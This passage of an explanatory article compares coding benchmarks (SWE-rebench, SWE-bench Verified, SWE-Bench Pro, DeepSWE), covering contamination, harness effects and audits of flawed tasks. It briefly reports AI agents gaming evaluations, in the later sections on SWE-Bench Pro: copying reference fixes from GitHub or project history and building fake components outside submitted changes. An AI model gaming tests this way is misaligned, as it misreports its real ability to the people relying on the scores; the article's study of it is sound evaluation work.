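Readers can choose which task dates to include. If any of those tasks is older than a model's release, the board shows the model's result in red, as possibly contaminated. Most new models start out red, because a set of tasks that are all newer than the model can't be ready on launch day and the team uses tasks it has already collected. GPT-5.4, for example, came out on 5 March 2026, and its first results were on tasks from February. Such a result is still far less likely to be contaminated than one on an old benchmark,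 since a lab has little time to train on a fix that appeared a few weeks before release.

Fresh tasks also have a weakness, which is that the project's real fix is already online when the test runs, so an agent with web access could look it up. The team turned off web search in Claude Code and Codex. They couldn't turn it off in Junie, JetBrains' agent, so they checked by hand that its results didn't rely on searching beyond the task's GitHub repository. That is a loose standard, because the repository contains the fix.

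The SWE-rebench team publishes the tasks it has used, and *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) listed 860 of them with ready-made environments. Outsiders can check these tasks for mistakes, but labs can also train on them, so the team has to keep finding new ones. It can't rerun every old model each time. The February table had scores for 34 models and coding tools but none for another 63. Claude Opus 4.5 had no score, so the table couldn't show whether Opus 4.6 was an improvement.

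### Changes to the rules

In 2025 the team suspected that its harness was lowering some models' scores. GPT-5 unexpectedly did worse at high effort than at medium. The team first blamed its limit of 80 steps per task, but doubling the limit only raised the high-effort score from 36.3% to 38.3%. It then suspected that GPT-5 needed its reasoning from earlier steps, which the harness was discarding. With that reasoning kept, GPT-5 scored 41.2% at medium effort. The team left this result off the leaderboard because other reasoning models didn't have the same advantage in its harness. By the November 2025 update, all OpenAI models could keep their reasoning.

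The cost figures on the August 2025 leaderboard also needed correcting because the team hadn't switched on caching for Anthropic's models. Caching lets users pay less for text they send repeatedly, and it cut Claude Sonnet 4's cost from $5.29 to $0.91 per task.

For the February 2026 tasks, the SWE-rebench team removed two aids designed for weaker models. The first was a worked example in the instructions, which current models don't need in order to plan and call tools. The second was an 80-step limit, which stopped models that got stuck in loops. Newer models rarely get stuck this way, so the limit mostly interrupted useful work. Without it, Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 154 steps per task. For some tasks, the team also began telling models the names of the functions that the tests call, so that a good solution wouldn't fail for using different names.

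Scores went up a lot between January's tasks and February's. Opus 4.6 rose from 51.7% to 65.3%, and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5 rose from 42.1% to 62.8%. The tasks and the rules changed at the same time, so these scores can't show how much each change contributed.

The team then replaced its small monthly sets with larger batches to test models on a wider range of problems and get more dependable scores. AI-RADAR's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes an update with 110 tasks from March, April and part of May 2026. Increasing the number of tasks from 48 in the January set to 110 reduces the standard error by about a third. But some tasks are more than two months old by the time the results appear, and a model released in the meantime may have trained on them.

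The technology site TheWinCentral has reported results for two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, probably from the larger batch. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 solved 51 tasks in all five attempts and averaged 58.9%, which is possible only if the set had at least 87 tasks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, solved 39 tasks in all five attempts. GPT-5.5 cost $0.98 per task at medium effort. At the highest effort it averaged 62.7% for $2.25 per task, so on 110 tasks a user would pay more than twice as much for about four more solutions. Opus 4.8 scored almost the same as Opus 4.7 with a third fewer tokens.

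### Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5

From the start, Badertdinov and colleagues used fresh tasks to look for signs of contamination in SWE-bench Verified. They compared seven open-weight models on that benchmark and on tasks from March and April 2025. All seven did worse on the new tasks. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 had the largest drop, from 39.7% to 21.3%. It led the previous version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but trailed it by 0.6 points on the new tasks. This reversal looks suspicious but is not clear evidence of contamination, since the March version led by 2.6 points on tasks from January 2025. The paper concluded only that contamination might have inflated some models' scores.

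The same comparison included Llama 4 Maverick, which solved 12.2% of the new tasks. As on Aider's test, it was well behind DeepSeek V3. Some of these tasks dated from late April, so hosts had had a few weeks to fix their copies of the model. This is further evidence against Meta's explanation that bad hosting was to blame.

A comparison from early 2026 seemed more damning. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and the Chinese company MiniMax released its open-weight model M2.5 a week later, according to Verdent's *MiniMax M2.5* (2026). The online magazine Aigazine reported almost equal launch scores on SWE-bench Verified, 80.8% for Opus 4.6 and 80.2% for M2.5. But on SWE-rebench's 48 tasks from January, AI-RADAR reported 51.7% for Opus 4.6 and 39.6% for M2.5, which correspond to 124 and 95 successes in 240 attempts. AI-RADAR's figures for two Kimi models match the Nebius team's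 own notes for that month.

The SWE-bench team had also included both models in its February rerun of SWE-bench Verified, in one plain harness. The AI-written blog behind gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reproduced the results. With SWE-rebench's February tasks added, the full record is:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 | Opus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, launch scores | 80.8% | 80.2% | 0.6 points |
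| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench team's run | 75.6% | 75.8% | −0.2 points |
| SWE-rebench, January (48 tasks) | 51.7% | 39.6% | 12.1 points |
| SWE-rebench, February (57 tasks) | 65.3% | 54.6% | 10.7 points |

The drop from 80% to 40% doesn't by itself prove that MiniMax had trained on the answers, because the tasks differ in difficulty. People had screened SWE-bench Verified for impossible tasks, but nobody had done the same for SWE-rebench. January's tasks were also unusually hard. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 63.3% on the 48 tasks from December 2025, according to a copy of the SWE-rebench board, and 43.8% on January's tasks, according to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*. The model was already on the board in November, so it can't have trained on either set, and its score still fell by almost 20 points.

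Opus 4.6's score on January's tasks was 29.1 points below its launch score, and MiniMax M2.5's was 40.6 points below. Harder tasks should lower both models' scores, so the 11.5-point difference between the drops is more informative than either drop alone. If attempts at the same task always agree and the two models' results correlate at 0.5, as in the earlier calculation for Real-SWE, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points. The difference is suggestive, but it could be due to chance.

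Two models' scores can fall by very different amounts without contamination. Between December and January, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost 19.5 points and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 10.4, a difference of about 9 points on tasks newer than both models. This comparison uses two sets of 48 tasks, so it is noisier than comparing one such set with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

February's results make it less likely that MiniMax M2.5 trailed Opus 4.6 by chance. Over both months, Opus 4.6 was about 11 points ahead on 105 tasks, with a standard error of about 5 points under the same assumptions. MiniMax M2.5 was probably the weaker model on recent tasks, although the two were equal on SWE-bench Verified.

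The reason is harder to establish. Contamination is a serious possibility, and that same month OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) called the test increasingly contaminated. But OpenAI discussed Claude Opus 4.5 as one of its examples, so Anthropic's scores may be inflated too. If so, the difference between the drops would only show which model had benefited more from contamination.

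MiniMax could also have trained on similar tasks without using any of the test's answers. Verdent says that the company trained M2.5 in more than 200,000 environments based on real-world work. The 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench come from only 12 projects, and 850 of them come from Django, a framework for building websites, according to Willison's list. SWE-rebench's 57 February tasks came from 46 projects. A model trained heavily on Django will do better on SWE-bench than on most other code, and a lab could train it that way without cheating.

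Saturation could also have hidden Opus's lead, since both models already solved around 80% of SWE-bench Verified and some of the remaining tasks are flawed.

The SWE-rebench harness may also have suited Opus better. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that the small model GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% with a bare terminal and 50.7% in OpenAI's Codex. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with the bare terminal, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. MiniMax's models seem to be more sensitive to the harness. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists the earlier MiniMax M2.1 at 70.4% to 74.8% in three harnesses, and Opus 4.5 at 77.8% to 79.0%.

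This probably isn't the main reason for an 11-point gap. MiniMax M2.5 matched Opus 4.6 in the SWE-bench team's harness, which was also very simple. The 80-step limit doesn't seem to be responsible either, because the gap was almost as large after the Nebius team removed it.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern as MiniMax M2.5. It also scored 75.8% in the SWE-bench team's run, but only 52.5% on SWE-rebench's February tasks, 2 points below MiniMax. So the cause is more likely a problem with SWE-bench Verified, whether contamination, narrowness or saturation, than misconduct specific to MiniMax.

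A developer choosing between the two models in early 2026 didn't need to know why MiniMax M2.5 did worse than Opus 4.6 on recent tasks when the launch scores suggested it was as good. M2.5 was still much cheaper, at about 24 cents per successful solution on February's tasks, compared with $1.72 for Opus 4.6. The two could be compared again on the 110 tasks from March to May, which are newer than either model because both came out before March. At February's prices, five attempts by each model at all 110 tasks would cost about $690.

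### Nebius's interests

Nebius, formerly Yandex N.V., makes its money from companies that build and use AI. In July 2026 it agreed to supply $1 billion of computing power to Reflection AI, an American start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, according to ServerNews' *Стартап Reflection AI приобретёт вычислительные мощности Nebius на $1 млрд* (2026). Nebius may therefore end up ranking its own customers' models. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, MiniMax and StepFun, whose models it already ranks, have helped pay for the tests by giving credits for running those models.

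The benchmark also serves as advertising for Nebius. Golubev's announcement, *SWE-rebench*, appeared on the company's website above links to its cloud service and to Token Factory, which sells access to open-weight models. Nebius gains if customers decide that open-weight models are good enough, because they can then run those models on its machines. The MiniMax result goes against that interest, which makes it more believable.

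Nebius also supplies training data. Badertdinov and colleagues released their 21,336 tasks for training and testing agents, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) added 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. Both sets are free, and their tasks are very similar to the ones Nebius will later use to test models. A model trained on them won't have seen the answers to those later tasks, but it could still become better at SWE-rebench than at programming in general, as MiniMax M2.5 may have done with SWE-bench.

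## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: repeat runs and audits

SWE-rebench takes its task format from SWE-bench, the coding test that AI companies have quoted most in launch announcements. They usually quote SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of tasks that OpenAI and SWE-bench's makers selected in 2024. In 2025 the data company Scale AI released a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders have rerun models on both tests, and most of their scores were within a few points of the launch scores. Both tests still lost much of their standing after OpenAI examined the tasks and found many of them unfair.

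### Turning GitHub issues into tasks

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Filters similar to those SWE-rebench later used reduced these to 2,294 tasks.

Each task has the same two kinds of tests as Revelo's tasks. In SWE-bench, the fail-to-pass tests check that the model resolved the issue, and the pass-to-pass tests check that it broke nothing else.

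The model gets an issue of about 195 words and a project of about 438,000 lines of code, and the reference solution changes 33 lines on average. Much of the work is finding the code that needs to change. In the first experiments, a search program chose which files to show the model. Even when it could show the model 27,000 tokens, it missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks.

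Some tasks were nearly impossible for any model. Programmers write a pull request's tests to check their own change, often after a discussion that the model never sees. When OpenAI introduced the Verified set, it pointed to a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The test requires the function to issue a warning in the exact words that the programmers settled on later.

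To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task on whether the issue was clear and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the rest, it took as many as it could that would take an engineer more than an hour, then added others at random to reach 500. Only 45 of the 500 would take that long. According to Willison, 231 of the 500 come from Django.

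GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench. Its score also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the answers.

### Running the models again

The full Verified leaderboard ranks whole systems, in which developers combine a model with any harness they like. To compare the models themselves, the SWE-bench team runs each one in mini-SWE-agent, a small harness that offers nothing but a command line. These runs are now the default view on the official site, and SWE-bench lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its funders. The testing firm Vals AI has run the same models on the same 500 tasks, also in mini-SWE-agent, so its results provide a check on the SWE-bench team's own:

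| Model | SWE-bench team, February 2026 | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.8% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 66.6% |

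The two sets of results differ by 2 points on average and by at most 3.4. Bjarnason and colleagues found differences of about that size when they repeated a run, and the effort settings may have differed too. Still, the differences are large enough to change the order of the models. Willison found it interesting that Opus 4.5 had beaten the newer Opus 4.6 by about a point, but in Vals AI's runs Opus 4.6 came first, and GPT-5.2 rose from a tie for fifth to third. Both testers put the Claude Haiku model last, so readers can use the table to tell the top of the top ten from the bottom, but not to separate models ranked next to each other.

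Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 scored 5.2 and 4.4 points lower, respectively, in the rerun than at launch. Opus 4.5 scored 4.1 points below the 80.9% that *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the tracking site There's An AI For That, lists as Anthropic's own figure. Companies choose the harness and settings for their own runs, so gaps of this size aren't surprising. All three models dropped by about the same amount, so the rerun doesn't suggest that either company inflated its scores more than the other.

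Willison noted that the shared harness leaves out the companies' own tools. The rerun also left out GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's best coding model at the time.

A company's own harness doesn't always give its models higher scores. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, but Claude Code cost a third as much per task and took a quarter of the time. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, the Center for AI Safety found that OpenAI's models scored higher in Codex than with a bare terminal (54.7% versus 50.5% for GPT-5.4). Because the difference can go either way, no standard correction would convert one kind of score into the other.

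In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the harness for its 484-task version of SWE-bench Verified, along with the test environments and the limits on how much a model could read and write. When it reran the key models, their scores rose significantly, and it now hides the older results by default. The earlier scores had been too low, which is a reason for caution when an outside score is below a launch score.

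None of these runs could reveal faults in the tasks, because a test that rejects a correct solution will reject it whoever runs it, and a model that has memorized an answer can reproduce it in any harness.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It took the 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. A further team checked every problem they reported. The results appeared on 23 February 2026 in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026):

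| Finding | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| All flawed tasks | 59.4% | 82 |

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The task is to produce diagrams that show the types a programmer has written in the code. The accepted fix happened to add a function called "get_annotation", and the tests import that function by name. A model that solves the problem using a different function name fails at the import, before the tests check its solution.

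The example of too-wide tests comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. One pull request fixed three separate issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with, so its audit could find tests that were too strict but was unlikely to find any that were too lenient. The audit also focused on failures by OpenAI's own model, so it would probably have missed a bad test that only Claude or Gemini failed.

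OpenAI also looked for contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these, a Django task, require a setting called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1 and guessed that the hidden tests would check for it. This information came from Django's published release notes, so the model could have learned it without training on SWE-bench. But a programmer fixing the issue at the time couldn't have known about it.

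To test directly whether models had memorized the tasks, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answer to each task and up to 15 turns to get the same details from another model. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and fix from its identification number alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. The example for GPT-5.2 is weaker because the model had a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and it proposed returning early in that case, as most programmers would. However, it also mentioned that the real fix covered missing passwords.

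OpenAI published its most striking examples but not how often models recalled an answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without the code, and human experts checked whether its replies contained details it hadn't yet received. Each model recalled something specific about more than 65% of the tasks, and parts of the fix or tests for more than 18%.

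The 18% is harder to explain by guessing than the 65%, which includes cases where a model only named the right file or function and could have guessed it. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time for code outside it.

Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguise left scores unchanged on SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, which are newer than the models, so it probably doesn't make the tasks harder in themselves. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell because the models could no longer rely on their familiarity with the code. Some of that familiarity is useful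 for work on Django, but it won't help with a company's private code.

### Scores above the apparent ceiling

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best launch score in February 2026 was just below that, and the slow progress of the previous months looked like models approaching a ceiling.

By September 2026, 16 models in Vals AI's table had scored above 84%, more than they could have reached by solving only the unflawed tasks. Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, solving 485 tasks and failing 15. Even if all 15 failures were among the 82 flawed tasks, it solved the other 67.

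Memory could account for many of these. When *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded the tasks it identified as contaminated, the scores of the top ten systems on the official Verified leaderboard fell by up to 11.8% of their value overall, but by more than 20% on tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours. Newer models have also gained the most on these longer tasks. In Vals AI's runs, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 43% of them and Opus 5 solved 90%. But there are only 42 such tasks, and a model that had become better at programming would also improve most on the hard ones.

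"Flawed" also covered a range of problems. OpenAI said the flaws made tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and it had selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, which can include tasks that o3 sometimes solved. A model might well call its function "get_annotation", since that is a natural name, and a careful model might notice and fix the other two faults in SymPy's function without being asked. Epoch AI had reviewed the set earlier and judged its error rate relatively low, at 5% to 10%, or 25 to 50 tasks. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but even its lower estimate would mean that Opus 5 solved at least 10 flawed tasks, which would still need an explanation.

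Models could also copy the real fix, because SWE-bench's containers once included it in their project history. Vals AI describes its test environments as isolated but doesn't mention blocking network access.

These causes are hard to separate because newer models are usually better at programming and also have more discussion of SWE-bench in their training data. Most likely all of the causes contributed. A rise from 40% to 75% on this test was probably mostly real progress, but we can conclude little from the difference between 90% and 97%.

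### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Scale AI had designed Pro to avoid Verified's problems. About a third of Verified's tasks need a change of only one or two lines. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) excludes such small changes, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. No project supplies more than about 100 of Pro's tasks, so none can dominate as Django does in Verified.

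SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks in three parts. The 731 public tasks come from open-source projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. Another 858 tasks from similar projects are kept secret to check later whether models are too well adapted to the public ones. The last 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from start-ups.

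The task descriptions are also more complete. People rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements, and named any functions or classes the tests call. If done properly, these changes would have prevented the "get_annotation" problem.

At its launch in September 2025, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reported that GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 23.1%. On tasks from start-ups' code, GPT-5's score fell to 14.9% and Opus 4.1's to 17.8%.

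Eight months later the best public score was 80.3%, up from 23.3%. That rise overstates the progress, because the starting figure was too low. The same GPT-5 model scores 41.8% on Scale Labs' current leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*. The later run used high effort, while the first run seems to have used medium, since its 14.9% on the private code matches the medium-effort figure in Deng and colleagues' paper. According to the leaderboard, some runs also had a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns, while others had no cost cap and a limit of 250 turns. The change of setup therefore raised GPT-5's score by 18.5 points, about a third of the rise.

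Companies soon began to publish their own Pro scores. Morph, a maker of coding tools that tracks benchmark results, warns that these run 15 to 30 points higher than Scale AI's. For three models that the Center for AI Safety also tested, in a bare terminal, the difference is much smaller:

| Model | Launch score | Scale Labs | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 59.1% | 50.5% |
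| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 51.9% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 45.9% | 51.4% |

Scale Labs gives a margin of 3.6 points on each of its scores. Only its score for Opus 4.5 is clearly below the launch score, and the Center for AI Safety's score for that model matches Anthropic's almost exactly. As with SWE-bench Verified, people who reran SWE-Bench Pro found little wrong with the companies' reported scores.

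### The audit of July 2026

OpenAI also audited Pro and published the results on 8 July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time language models did much of the work. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks judged broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the full set.

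Many of the faults were of the same kind OpenAI had found in Verified. Tests checked for details that the task description omitted, or the description was misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites an Open Library task whose instructions specify one space while the hidden test requires two. Other tests were too weak and let incomplete work pass. The engineers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

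Weak tests raise scores, so they should be left out when calculating the highest fair score. Excluding them leaves about 23% of tasks unfairly hard by the agents' count and 25% by the engineers'. That would put the highest fair score at 75% to 77%, but the best model had already reached 80.3%. Again, either some of the "broken" tasks were solvable or models had found the answers in some other way.

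When the Center for AI Safety set up its runs, it caught agents searching the project history for the fix or downloading it from the internet, and it had to block both. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June for the same reason, The Decoder reports. It replaced Pro with DeepSWE, whose maker, Datacurve, had already published a critical audit of Pro.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew its February recommendation of the benchmark. It did not name a replacement.

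### A company that audits its own exam

OpenAI had an obvious interest in both results. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic held the best launch score, and GPT-5.2 had just tied for fifth in the SWE-bench team's rerun. The Pro audit came out one day before GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the dates in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. On Morph's list, Sol has 64.6% on Pro, compared with 80.0% for Claude Fable 5.

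Many critics of the timing pointed to Grok 4.5. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reported complaints that OpenAI had disowned the test as soon as Grok 4.5 overtook OpenAI. Grok 4.5 has 64.7% on Morph's list, so its lead over Sol is less than one task. The 15-point gap between Sol and Claude Fable 5 is a better reason for suspicion.

However, OpenAI had helped create Verified, so in February it was criticising its own work, and its first example of contamination was its own model. It also had more resources than most outsiders, including 64 attempts per task and engineers to read them. It is sensible to check such an audit, which is easier if the auditor publishes its findings for each task. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to include such a record.

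The best check on OpenAI's findings came from Scale AI, which had the opposite interest. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the repaired version of the benchmark that Scale AI released in October 2026, and doesn't dispute OpenAI's findings. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Scale AI and two at Reflection AI, which develops its own models. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks that two AI-assisted audits had flagged. When they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. If the fault lay in a test, they usually removed the task, because changing tests to match the instructions would have changed what the benchmark measured.

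Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, which together make 66% of the public set. That figure overstates the share of unfair tasks, because for 223 of them the only specific repair was to the files that control the grading, for example to stop it from running a project's entire test suite. Counting only the kinds of fault that OpenAI had looked for gives 190 tasks, or 26%, close to the 200 that OpenAI's agents had found. In 141 of these the tests required something unstated, in 15 the instructions contradicted the tests, and in 34 the tests were too weak. Scale AI had read OpenAI's audit and may not have picked the same tasks, but it had a strong incentive to arrive at a lower number.

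The repair also showed how much copying had raised scores. With internet access, one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When Scale AI blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss equal to 16% of the public set. Dan and colleagues now let the model connect only to the service it runs on. They also grade its changes in a fresh copy of the project, because some agents that couldn't download a missing component had made a fake one outside their submitted changes.

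Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.5%, up from 64.6% on the original test, where it failed about 259 tasks. Even if those included all 89 that Scale AI removed, Sol had failed about 170 of the remaining tasks, compared with 29 now. The setups may have differed, but many of the old failures clearly came from flaws in the tasks. Dan and colleagues checked 27 of the rewritten instructions. Every earlier run had failed on 18 of those tasks, and all the leading models now solve 15 of the 18.

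Clearer instructions also make a task easier, and even with the internet blocked, a model may still have memorized a fix that was public before its training. So the 99.4% has some of the same uncertainty as the 97% on Verified. It also leaves almost no room to rank the best models. Scale AI selected 51 harder tasks for that purpose, but they can't separate the top four systems either. They are better at separating systems lower in the ranking. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30 of the 51 and GPT-6 Astra solved 46, although the two tied on the other 591 tasks.

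After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 came first and second on the full set, followed by the open-weight Kimi K3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came fourth at 96.9%.

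## DeepSWE: new tasks and an audit of a rival test

SWE-bench, SWE-rebench and SWE-Bench Pro all build their tasks from code changes that programmers have already published. This takes little work, but the answers are online from the start, and whoever wrote the tests had one solution in mind. In late May 2026 the start-up Datacurve released DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks that programmers wrote for it. Datacurve also published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, in which it concluded that the older benchmark had graded about a third of the runs wrongly.

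### Tasks without a published answer

Datacurve gets its tasks through Shipped, a platform where programmers compete for bounties. Many of these programmers maintain or regularly contribute to the projects they write tasks for, as the Datacurve engineer James Shi (2026) explained in *DeepSWE*, a conference talk. The tasks cover 91 open-source projects in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. Most projects supply only one task, so a model can't do well through familiarity with a single project, as it can with Django on SWE-bench Verified.

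Some tasks start from an unresolved GitHub issue, but the task's author always writes a new solution and never merges it into the project. A model trained before the release can't have memorised that solution, and an agent can't find it in the project's history. In one task, the model has to add support for configuration files to Cliffy, a toolkit for building command-line programs. This includes rules for merging several files and deciding which setting takes precedence.

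DeepSWE's requests are shorter than SWE-Bench Pro's, and its solutions are longer. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* gives averages of 2,158 characters for a request and 668 added lines in seven files for a reference solution, compared with 4,614 characters, 120 lines and five files for SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI had made Pro's requests longer partly to name the functions that the tests call. DeepSWE needs this less because its authors write the tests by hand to check what the program does, whatever the functions are called. The median DeepSWE task has 38 hidden tests, according to entrpi's *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*.

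*When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* (2026) describes an example from SWE-Bench Pro of what Datacurve wanted to avoid. The accepted solution to one task puts some of the logic in a small internal function called "parseRpmQfLine". An agent wrote the same logic directly where the program needed it, which works just as well. But the tests import "parseRpmQfLine" by name, and that name doesn't appear in the request, so the tests couldn't run and the correct solution failed. The same fault occurred with "get_annotation" in SWE-bench Verified.

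Datacurve runs every model four times on each task, using mini-SWE-agent without internet access. Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, notes that running out of time or context counts as a failure, while errors in the model provider's service don't count at all.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

For the audit, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten agent configurations three times on every task. An LLM judge then read the agent's work and decided whether the code solved the problem. Noqta, a technology website, puts the number of runs at 789 on SWE-Bench Pro and 735 on DeepSWE. Datacurve compared the judge's decisions with the verifiers':

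| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier failed a solution that the judge considered correct | 24% | 1.1% |
| Verifier passed a solution that the judge considered wrong | 8.5% | 0.3% |

VentureBeat writes that Pro's verifiers rejected correct solutions 24% of the time, which almost certainly means 24% of all runs, not 24% of correct solutions. It also reports that the verifiers were wrong on about a third of the runs, which matches the sum of that 24% and the 8.5% for accepting incorrect solutions. If the two figures were instead shares of the correct and incorrect solutions respectively, the overall error rate couldn't exceed 24%.

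This makes the result worse for SWE-Bench Pro. The verifiers' scores were on average 15.5 points lower than the judge's, whatever the pass rate. If half of the runs passed the verifiers, for example, the judge considered 65.5% of all runs correct, and the verifiers rejected more than a third of those.

The exact figures are uncertain because a bad test usually affects every run of its task. With 30 tasks, the standard error of the 24% figure could be as high as 8 points. Even so, the gap between 24% and DeepSWE's 1.1% (about eight runs) is too large to be due to chance.

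*When the Ruler Is Wrong* raises a more serious objection, that nobody outside Datacurve has measured how often the judge is wrong. The write-up of Shi's talk notes that Datacurve's later technical report describes the figures as disagreements between verifier and judge, not as error rates. A judge that was too lenient would mark many failed solutions as correct. But the same judge also read hundreds of DeepSWE runs, many of them failures, and almost never disagreed with the verifier, so general leniency can't explain the 24%.

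DeepSWE's low figures are less impressive than they look, because Datacurve had already removed many of the disagreements that a language model would notice. Before finishing each task, it had agents attempt the task and used a language model to find cases that the tests might misjudge, which a person then corrected. SWE-Bench Pro hadn't gone through that process, so the audit probably exaggerates the difference between the two tests. Its findings about Pro were broadly right, though, since OpenAI's audit in July found the same kinds of fault.

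The audit also found that Pro's instruction not to modify the tests made agents less likely to write and run their own. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did so in more than 80% of runs on DeepSWE, which has no such instruction, but in only 28% and 18% of runs on Pro, respectively. Agents that check their work less probably make more mistakes, so the instruction may have lowered Pro's scores.

### Copied fixes

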